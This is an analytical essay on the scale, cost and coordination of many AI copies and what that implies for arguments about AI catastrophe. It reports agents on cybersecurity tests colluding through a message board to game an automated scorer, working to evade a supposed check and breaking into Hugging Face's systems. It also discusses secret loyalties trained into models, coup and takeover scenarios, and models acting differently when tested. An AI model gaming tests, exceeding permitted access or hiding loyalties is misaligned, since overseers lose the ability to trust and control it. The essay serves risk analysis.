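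Electricity adds little to the cost of running one copy. Dean puts the peak power use of a Blackwell chip at 1,700 watts, including its share of the data centre's power use. At that rate, all 3.4 million chips would draw 5.8 gigawatts, or about 10 watts per copy with short texts and 400 watts with long ones. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 400 watts costs four cents an hour.

For the largest populations, electricity supply is a more serious limit. A billion copies at 400 watts each would need 400 gigawatts, nearly a third of US generating capacity. Dean expected AI data centres worldwide to reach about 60 gigawatts by the end of 2027, enough for 150 million such copies if they ran nothing else. More efficient chips would raise that number, but a company that wants another hundred million copies may have to wait for new power stations.

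### What a copy costs to run

At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million written tokens, a copy that writes 84 tokens a second costs $12 an hour. Running a million copies all year would cost $106 billion, not counting the tokens they read. With Kimi K2.6, at $4 per million, it would cost about $11 billion. OpenAI was spending around $13 billion a year on computing in mid-2025, so it could have afforded a million copies at Kimi K2.6's price, but not at Fable 5.2's. A company running its own model would pay less than the list price, because the list price includes its profit.

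An employer cares more about the price of an hour's worth of human work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated this price as a separate obstacle to AGI. They estimated a 16% chance that by 2043 an AGI could do an hour's worth of human work for less than $25, assuming that somebody had already found the right algorithms and a way for AGIs to learn quickly. They thought a brain was about 100,000 times more cost-efficient than computer hardware, and they expected hardware to improve by a factor of at most 100 in 15 years.

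On tasks that models can do, the price is already around or below their threshold. GPT-5 did an hour's worth of METR's software tasks for $1 to $10. If Fable 5.2 needed as many tokens, the same work would cost $4 to $40.

Failures make successful work more expensive. In the Center for AI Safety's July test on freelance projects, Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and produced acceptable work on 15.8% of projects. If it spent the whole budget each time, each accepted project cost about $950. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours, so this is around $80 per hour of human work replaced, not counting the time someone spent checking which results were acceptable. Fable 5.2 has since scored 41.3%, which would cut the cost to about $30 per hour if the budget were the same.

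These costs also depend on demand for the chips. A company that reserves a million copies for its own research gives up the income from renting them to customers, and demand for tokens has been growing much faster than supply.

### How many are running now

Millions of copies may already be running, if each conversation counts as one. Four billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each come to 185 million tokens a second. If each reply is produced at 35 to 100 tokens a second, OpenAI's chips are generating 2 to 5 million replies at any moment. The average message length is Epoch AI's assumption, but at 1,000 tokens per message and 35 tokens a second, the total would still exceed a million.

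But each of these copies runs for a minute or two and answers a single person, so together they are very different from a workforce. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at a time on its main internal platform. If each wrote 50 tokens a second continuously, they would produce 130 billion tokens a day. At GPT-5's rates, that would be enough to do the work of 16,000 to 160,000 people. The true amount is probably smaller, because agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish or for someone to answer a question.

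Groups of agents working on one problem have been smaller still. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and the main stage of the Bun port used 64. Chan and colleagues mention about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take cybersecurity tests separately in July 2026. The agents found a way to exchange messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

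A shortage of chips is probably not the main reason these groups are so much smaller than the estimates. Someone has to find enough suitable work for 30,000 agents and then deal with what they produce. Anthropic also needs its chips for training and for paying customers. The world's capacity to run models is growing by a factor of 3.4 a year. If Anthropic increased its number of agents only at that rate, it would take almost three years to go from 30,000 to a million. It could get there much sooner by taking chips from customers.

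Future counts will also depend on what people decide to call one copy. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts how many AI systems will have features such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence. He counts one model on one group of chips as a hundred systems if it acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people. He expects there could be hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

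Most of those virtual friends would be idle at any given time. If a hundred million people each talked to one for half an hour a day, only about 2 million copies would be running on average. This helps explain why Shiller doubts that chips will be the main limit, even though Epoch AI expects a shortage. The number of virtual friends depends on demand, and most people will probably want only a few. Demand for agents that write software may be less limited, because they can work all night and one owner may want a thousand more.

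## Do a million copies equal a million experts?

If each copy of an expert-level system had a separate job, a million copies could do roughly what a million experts do. On one shared project, they would probably achieve much less than a million times what one copy could, because they would repeat one another's work, spend effort on coordination and make many of the same mistakes. Nobody has tested a group anywhere near that size. A Google study that compared teams with single agents tested at most nine agents together, and the best-documented large group had about 1,200.

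### Separate jobs and shared projects

A million copies preparing tax returns can work independently, so doubling the number of copies doubles the number of returns. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research works differently. A factory can sell two identical robots, but two teams that write the same paper add only one paper's worth of knowledge. Extra researchers speed up progress only if somebody can split the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

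Searching for a solution falls somewhere in between. Suppose each copy has a one-in-10,000 chance of proving a certain theorem, and a program can check the proofs. If the attempts are independent, 10,000 copies have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 46,000 have a 99% chance. The remaining 954,000 of a million copies would add almost nothing, so they would be more useful working on other theorems.

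A million human experts would run into these limits too, so they couldn't finish one project a million times as fast as one expert. The comparison therefore depends on whether copies are easier to organize than people and whether they have as many different ideas.

### What copies can do that people can't

Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that a new copy can start with the same weights, notes and instructions as one that already knows how a company works, while a new employee may need months to learn. The company could also copy a whole team whose members work unusually well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once.

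Patel expects management to change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow everything that some 200,000 employees do, so he relies on summaries that have passed through layers of managers. Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of Pichai that all follow the same strategy. A central version would learn from the copies, through written summaries or direct changes to its weights, and then send out better copies. The copies would exchange their internal numerical representations instead of words, which he thinks would leave almost no room for misunderstanding.

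He also borrows an argument from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who found that societies tend to be more inventive when ideas spread easily among many people. Millions of copies that share everything would have more chances to make a lucky mistake or try something new, and every useful result could reach all the other copies.

Developers can already copy a model together with its notes, but merging what the copies learn is much harder. An instance's weights normally stay fixed, so what it learns reaches the others only as text or through the next round of training. Direct exchange of internal representations is still at an early stage. Patel himself sees a benefit in keeping communication in something like words, because having to compress a thought can turn a mass of information into an insight.

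Copying a manager also copies the manager's misjudgements. If thousands of departments follow the same bad strategy, the firm has no department with a different strategy to compare them with. Patel accepts that a very large automated firm could lose touch with reality in this way, and thinks it would still need an outside test such as profit and loss.

### Trammell's ceiling on research

Trammell, who is Epoch AI's head of economics, accepts that copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. He expects a large one-time jump when AI takes over research, but a large jump still leaves a ceiling. His rule is:

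effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, what current methods can use in parallel)

Research inputs include researchers and computing power. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets researchers divide the work, carry it out at the same time, coordinate and combine the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's development of agent teams, which let one project make good use of more computing power at once.

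Trammell illustrates the ceiling with a robot factory whose engineers want to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over, before the factory becomes more productive. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the ceiling, because engineers could test many changes in parallel. Better robots might one day rebuild the factory much faster. The sequential part of the work is fixed in Amdahl's law, but Trammell asks how quickly people or AI systems can shrink it.

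The ceiling on useful researchers can start to matter suddenly. In a hypothetical example, a company starts with 1,000 AI researchers and methods that could keep 10,000 usefully busy. Each year, the number of researchers grows tenfold, while the number the methods can use doubles.

| Year | AI researchers | Number the methods can use | Effective researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
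| 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |

For the first year, every new researcher would contribute, and the company might reasonably expect this to continue. By year 3, 92% of its million researchers would add nothing. Trammell thinks human research has usually been like the first two rows, limited by too few researchers rather than too little ability to coordinate them. If so, we can learn little from past growth about where the ceiling is.

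This matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the usual argument, in which automated researchers improve the algorithms, better algorithms allow the same chips to run more researchers, and this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists usually test this by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If algorithms have improved more slowly, Trammell's model also predicts no explosion on a fixed stock of inputs. If they have improved faster, he distinguishes three cases:

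- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs. The explosion happens as in the usual models.
- It improves faster than technology in general, but more slowly than research inputs. An explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

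Trammell argues that a company could not run every possible experiment at once, even with vastly more chips. If each weight of a ten-trillion-weight model were only a single bit, there would still be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many even to store. Training runs also contain long chains of calculations that have to happen in order, so more chips allow a company to run more of them side by side but don't shorten any single run.

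Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Automated researchers may get better at choosing experiments as they grow in number, and they presumably won't leave to found rival companies. But he argues that nobody can predict when the explosion will happen without knowing how fast the ceiling rises, which hardly anyone has studied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

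### When a team does better than one agent

A controlled study on a much smaller scale shows that how well teams of agents perform depends heavily on the kind of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested 260 combinations of model, task set and form of organization. In the table, a turn is one round of reasoning and response. The last column shows how much errors multiply, with a single agent set at 1.

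| Form | How the agents work | Turns per task | Average success | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything in order | 7.2 | 46.6% | 1 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and the system joins their answers at the end | 11.4 | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | Agents discuss the task with one another | 26.1 | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | A coordinator hands out work and checks the results | 27.7 | 46.3% | 4.4 |
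| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some discussion between the other agents | 44.3 | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Every form got the same instructions, the same tools and the same total reasoning budget, which averaged about 4,800 tokens per trial. Each member of a team therefore had fewer rounds of work than the single agent. Without the equal budget, a team might win merely because it used more tokens.

Overall, the teams averaged 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied greatly between kinds of work. The percentages in the last two columns are relative to the single agent's score.

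| Task | Single agent's success | Best form of team | Worst form of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents. One agent can read the regulatory news about a merger while another studies the company's filings and a third looks at its operations, and the coordinator combines what they found. A single agent with the same budget has to do these tasks one after another and covers each less thoroughly.

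The Minecraft tasks are short chains of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone in place and crafts the wall. A centralized team had one agent look up the recipe, another do an unnecessary inventory check and a third craft the wall. The agents then used much of their budget telling each other things that a single agent would have known.

Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This was the most robust statistical result. As models improve, a single agent may therefore do better than a team at tasks that once suited a team. Teams won't necessarily become useless, since companies will presumably move them to harder work.

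Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2, though people sometimes quote the error factors as if independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), which announced the first version of the study, described the factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The latest version of the study defines it more narrowly, as the extra computing work caused by coordination failures.

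Factual errors fell by 23% on average when a coordinator or other agents checked the work, while teams whose agents never compared their work made 5% more factual errors than a single agent. The more complicated arrangements of hybrid teams led to misunderstandings and conflicts in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for centralized teams. On web research, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong coordinator. This is a small piece of evidence against relying on a brilliant AI manager.

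The equal budgets make this a fair test of how to organize a fixed amount of computing. It is a poor test of what happens when a company adds copies, because each copy would bring its own budget. The budgets were also tiny by the standards of current agents, since GPT-5 typically used at least 100,000 tokens on an hour-long programming task. All the models date from 2025. Even on these six sets of tasks, the formula that Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted explains only about 37% of the variation in success, down from 51% in the first version, which covered four sets. The formula is better at predicting which form of organization works best, and was right in 87% of cases not used to fit it.

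### How large can a team get?

Kim, Gu and colleagues also varied the size of some teams from one agent to nine. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, results were best at seven agents and then declined. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralized teams did best with fewer agents.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) gives a similar number for teams that build applications. Its title refers to Frederick Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, which warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The tokens each agent used fell as the team grew to about eight, because the agents shared the work, and then rose as coordination used more tokens. A team of eight may not be the fastest, though, and a company in a hurry might well pay for a larger one.

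The basic difficulty is that the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the team. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion. An organization that large wouldn't let everyone talk to everyone, so it would need a hierarchy. If each manager looks after ten agents, a million workers need about 111,000 managers in six layers. A worker's report must then go up six steps to reach the top. If 90% of the important information survives each step, only 53% reaches the top (0.9^6).

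The nearly lossless communication Patel describes would help most here. If 99.9% of the information survived each step, over 99% would reach the top, but somebody would still have to decide which of a million reports deserved attention.

### Why a million votes may count as ten

Perhaps the simplest use of many copies is to ask them all the same question and take the majority answer. This works very well if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each copy has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The majority answer from 11 copies is right 92% of the time, and the majority answer from 101 copies is almost always right.

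Copies of one model have the same weights, so nearly all of them probably get some of the same questions wrong. Suppose every copy gets the same 20% of questions wrong, and on the rest each copy is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each copy is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875).

| Number of votes | Majority correct, independent mistakes | Majority correct, 20% shared blind spots |
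|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 100% | 80% |

After about 11 copies have voted, asking more is a waste of money. The majority answer will also look very convincing when it is wrong, because almost all the copies will agree on it.

Something similar happens when copies estimate a number, such as how many weeks a project will take. If n estimates are equally good and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is as accurate as this many independent estimates:

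n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors in a million copies' estimates have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, their average is no better than that of ten independent estimates, and at a correlation of 0.5 it is no better than that of two.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

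Faulty questions probably explain some of these shared mistakes. When the official answer is wrong, the best models may all answer correctly and be counted as sharing a mistake. People also choose the same tempting wrong answers, so these figures can't show whether models are more alike than human experts are. But the figures compare different models, and two copies of one model should have more in common than these do.

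*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time.

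At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the same questions. With a reliable way to recognize correct answers, the group could have come close to that score. This is why large groups do well in programming and formal mathematics, where one correct attempt is enough and a program can find it among the failures. In law there is usually no such program, so a correct answer given by only one model is outvoted.

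Having copies review each other's work has the same problem. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated less accurate models because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The effect was often strongest for models from the same company. A copy can still catch another's slips, such as a file that won't open, but it is less likely to catch an error that follows from a false assumption they share.

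### Do copies have the same ideas?

Shared mistakes matter less in research if the copies try different things. A company could assign them different problems, but if copies choose those problems, they may all consider the same directions promising.

The evidence on ideas is less settled than the evidence on mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite two earlier studies. Wu and colleagues found that the programs a single model writes vary less than the programs it was trained on, and that making its output more random doesn't fix this. Wenger and Kenett found that different models' answers to creative tasks resemble each other much more than different people's answers do.

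*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the best-known claim of this kind. Its main example was that when models write a metaphor about time, their answers fall into only two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the metaphors in several ways and did not find just two groups. They also objected that the original paper judged the similarity of answers to one question against answers to unrelated questions, a baseline that would make any two metaphors about time look alike. Some similarity remained after a fairer comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

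They did find that changing the prompt reliably makes the answers more varied, so a company could tell each copy to start from a different theory, or give it different papers to read. But it is easier to vary the wording of answers than the judgement behind them, and nobody has shown that such prompts remove blind spots the copies share.

Mixing different models is another possible remedy, but the first results are disappointing. A weaker model may make different mistakes from a stronger one, but it also makes more mistakes overall. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The centralized teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. The decentralized teams gained two points, mostly because of their stronger members.

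Trammell calls the copies' present lack of variety a severe limitation. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, he writes, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects this to change eventually, because developers can reshape a neural network far more easily than a brain. Copies that had trained on different material for a year might differ more than the members of a human team. But they would lose some of the advantages of being copies, since no copy could rely on the others having the same knowledge.

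### The largest groups so far

The teams of agents assembled to write the C compiler and port Bun were small, and the Bun agents worked in separate groups, which reduced the need for coordination. OpenAI hasn't shown that its 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem achieved more than 1,000 would have. Anthropic's internal agents presumably work on many different tasks, so they are more like a large workforce than a large team.

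The best record of how a large group behaves comes from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a group that nobody planned. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on its cybersecurity tests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how about 1,200 of them came to use a shared message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. In five days, the group exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 per agent, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

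Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they shared the aim of getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. The group quickly organized around this aim, with dozens or hundreds of agents working on each of several large projects. They developed signals for stopping work, vetoing a plan and claiming a job. One agent became the main coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it, often through other agents.

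The coordinator soon ran into the problem Trammell describes, complaining of "too many duplicate efforts". The group still reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, in some cases because agents risked their own scores on experiments to learn something for the others. This is strong evidence that several hundred agents can divide up a complicated project without a human manager. It doesn't show how efficiently they did it, because there was no smaller group to compare them with. The agents were also not all copies of one model, since the tests included GPT-5.6 Sol, an unreleased model and others.

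The three investigators struggled to work out afterwards what the agents had done. They had over a thousand very long records, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, and could not be sure they would have noticed if it had misled them. A company with a million copies would face the same difficulty on a far larger scale whenever it wanted to know what they were doing.

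After reading a published description of the tests, the agents also came to share the mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had never built that check. For about two days before the attack, most of the activity on the message board was aimed at getting round the supposed check, and hundreds more agents joined the effort, apparently without correcting the mistake.

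## Why do these claims matter for arguments about catastrophe?

Four well-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe each depend on at least one of the three claims, but none requires all three in their strongest form. For example, someone who doubts that AI will ever do weeks of work in minutes may still worry about a system that can help one person build a weapon. The feared outcomes range from an engineered epidemic to people permanently losing control of their future.

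| Argument | Expertise | Speed | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems outnumber and overpower people | About human level, in nearly everything a remote worker does | Human speed is enough | Hundreds of millions |
| A small group seizes power without human helpers | Good enough for the jobs of officials and soldiers | Human speed is enough | One for each job replaced, perhaps millions |
| AI helps someone misuse biology or computers | Expert level in one dangerous field | Hardly matters in biology, helps in hacking | One may do |
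| AI research speeds itself up | Expert level in AI research | Helps, except with long experiments | Probably millions |

### Outnumbering people

Older arguments about AI takeover, such as Bostrom's, involve a superintelligence that invents new weapons or manipulates people too cleverly for them to notice. In his 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky tries to argue for the danger without assuming superintelligence. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilization and can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them, and should worry just as much about an equally large population of AI systems with ordinary human abilities.

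In Karnofsky's scenario, several hundred million AI copies are only a starting point. They could earn money as programmers or traders and use it to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the same chips. He thinks their numbers could reach billions and their economy could become at least as big as the human one. They would have no bodies, but they could pay or threaten people to act for them, and operate robots and military equipment remotely.

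The argument therefore depends on an enormous number of copies, but they don't have to work faster than humans. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was 7 million worker-equivalents. If that number grew 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as the world's capacity to run models, it would pass 300 million in about three years. The necessary ability is probably further away than the necessary chips, because Karnofsky's copies have to be able to do everything a remote worker can.

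A large population of AI systems also wouldn't necessarily act together against people. Karnofsky assumes that the systems want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, and he leaves the question of why to other essays. If each system served its owner instead, the AI systems of different companies and governments would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power protects people only if the systems side with their owners rather than with one another.

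The agents that attacked Hugging Face organized around an aim nobody had given them, so coordination on a smaller scale has already happened. But their aim was to pass a test, which is very different from trying to overthrow anyone. Copies of one model would probably share any dangerous tendency, which would make a conspiracy easier. It would also make the tendency easier to find, since a developer could examine a few copies instead of millions, provided that the copies behave the same way when they suspect a test as when they don't.

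Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people don't attack the government until they think they can win, and then suddenly start fighting.

### Seizing power without accomplices

In the second argument, the AI systems do exactly what someone tells them to do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set it out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Everyone who has seized or kept control of a country has needed soldiers who will fire on a crowd and officials who will carry out orders, and they can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to take power in Moscow, but the attempt collapsed within three days, partly because officers refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems had been doing those officers' jobs, the plotters might not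 have needed the officers' consent.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to have a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden while the army and the civil service adopted the model. Or a small group could have sole access to systems that are much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

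Secret loyalties are especially dangerous in software that can be copied exactly. If a plotter tried to bribe a million soldiers, somebody would talk, but a loyalty hidden in one set of weights would be present in every copy. A country's armed forces and civil service may have only a few million jobs, so filling them would take a modest number of copies. Officials would probably be much easier to replace than soldiers, because copies can do office work from a data centre but would need robots to guard a street, and robots would be harder to obtain than copies.

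One objection is that the state would have to hand over these jobs first, which would take years and happen publicly. Parliaments, courts and rival politicians could insist on keeping people in the important posts. Davidson and colleagues would reply that governments may hand over the jobs for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with another country's army, long before anyone plans a coup.

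AI officials could also make a coup harder. A developer can train a model to refuse illegal orders, and no one can pressure it by threatening its family. Chan and colleagues recommend requiring government systems to follow the law, publishing key information about how they should behave, and giving AI tools to the branches of government that check one another. These protections depend on who controls the training and on whether outsiders can detect a loyalty that someone has hidden in the model, which they currently can't be sure of doing.

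Sole access to the best systems would matter more if AI progress sped up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If progress were ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. This could tempt a government to use its lead before it disappeared, or tempt its rivals to attack first.

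### Help for people who want to do harm

Of the arguments for catastrophe, the one about misuse requires the least from AGI. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon might need only one copy of a system that has the relevant expertise and will answer every question they ask. The system wouldn't have to work fast or be good at unrelated subjects such as law and literature.

The best objection is that instructions are only part of the work. In the laboratory trial with novices, help from AI made no clear difference. But later models may be better at diagnosing a problem from a photograph or a vague description, and the trial provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training and lack only specialist advice.

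Low success rates are also less reassuring if many people try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that amateurs have a 20% chance of getting the planning right and then a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work, so 1% succeed. If AI raised the first figure to 90% and left the second unchanged, 4.5% would succeed. Laboratory work would still stop nearly everyone, but the same number of attempts would produce 4.5 times as many successes.

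Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines to explain a further problem in biology. AI might speed up the design of both equally, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to people one at a time. The limits on faster thinking would therefore slow the defence more than the attack. Stockpiles of protective equipment and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine would reduce the difference, but a government has to pay for them before it knows what the threat will be.

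A cyberattack doesn't require a laboratory, and the agents at Hugging Face showed that AI can carry out a real break-in. Speed and copies also matter more than in biology, because many instances can look for weaknesses at once. But defenders can use the same systems to find the weaknesses first. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other, although they note that human procedures may slow the defenders. An AI can write a fix within minutes, but a hospital may need weeks to test and install it on all its machines.

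Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also watch for customers who make such requests. These measures protect against misuse only where the developer controls access. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model to stop refusing.

### AI research that speeds itself up

The fourth argument is the modern version of Good's intelligence explosion. The feedback loop doesn't harm anyone by itself, but it could make the other three dangers arrive much sooner. It needs expertise in only one field, AI research, and enough copies to do most or all of that research. The 20 million or so AI researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate for one company would be far more than enough, if the systems were capable of the work.

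Their model has two quantities. A is the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given stock of chips. E is the amount of effective research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, since doubling E multiplies the rate by 2^λ. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0, each 1% improvement takes as much work as the last, and if β is higher, each takes more work than the last.

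Suppose AI now does all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, so Chan and colleagues assume that E grows in proportion to A, or E = kA. If we put this into the equation and divide by A, we get

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β. Dividing one by the other gives a single number to watch:

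r = λ / β

If r is above 1, progress accelerates. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady rate, and below 1 it gradually slows, even though AI is doing all the work.

Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates suggest, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

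The result is very sensitive to r. In the table, β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling always takes 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 121% | Never | – |
| 1 | 100% | Never | – |
| 1.2 | 87% | 31 months | About 90,000-fold |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | About 370-fold |
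| 1.9 | 53% | 9 months | About 13-fold |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but their 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21). Two of the three intervals include values below 1, so the same data are compatible with both an explosion and progress that fades out.

The last column matters because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are. If software could improve only a thousandfold, then at r = 1.2 progress would become about four times as fast and never reach ten times as fast.

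The value of λ, 1.40, is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of the extra people would probably repeat one another's work. Companies were also buying far more chips during the period the data cover, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips. If so, the true r is lower. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, and a more capable AI researcher may be worth more than the model assumes.

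The formula also cannot describe a sudden jump in the number of researchers. If a company went from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million AI ones, progress would become about 400,000 times as fast overnight at λ = 1.40. Chan and colleagues avoid this by starting from today's pace, and they acknowledge that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few percent a year. Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once would apply long before the number reached 20 million.

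The need for experiments could also slow the loop. A training run can take three months or more, and faster thinking doesn't shorten it, although a company could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. But experiments may not need to grow that much, because researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

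If the loop does take hold, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues, much of the danger would come from people and institutions staying as slow as they are now. It illustrates this by compressing the last hundred years of technological and political history into ten. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers could help, but a president would still need time to understand their advice and decide whether to trust it.

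### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

The calculation of r applies to a future in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead examine the feedback that already exists, and conclude that it probably could not keep AI progress accelerating without more people or chips.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In the years their data cover, companies' research effort and the efficiency of their algorithms each roughly tripled every year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points must make AI useful enough to triple research effort again, or about 15% more effort for each point.

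Cunningham and colleagues' best figure for the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly help programmers. In spring 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9% per point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff were very probably too optimistic. If AI only doubled their productivity, the gain was just over 4% per point.

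A twelvefold gain over the same 16 points would just reach the threshold. The later staff estimate was about that size, but it was for a stronger model and is weak evidence anyway.

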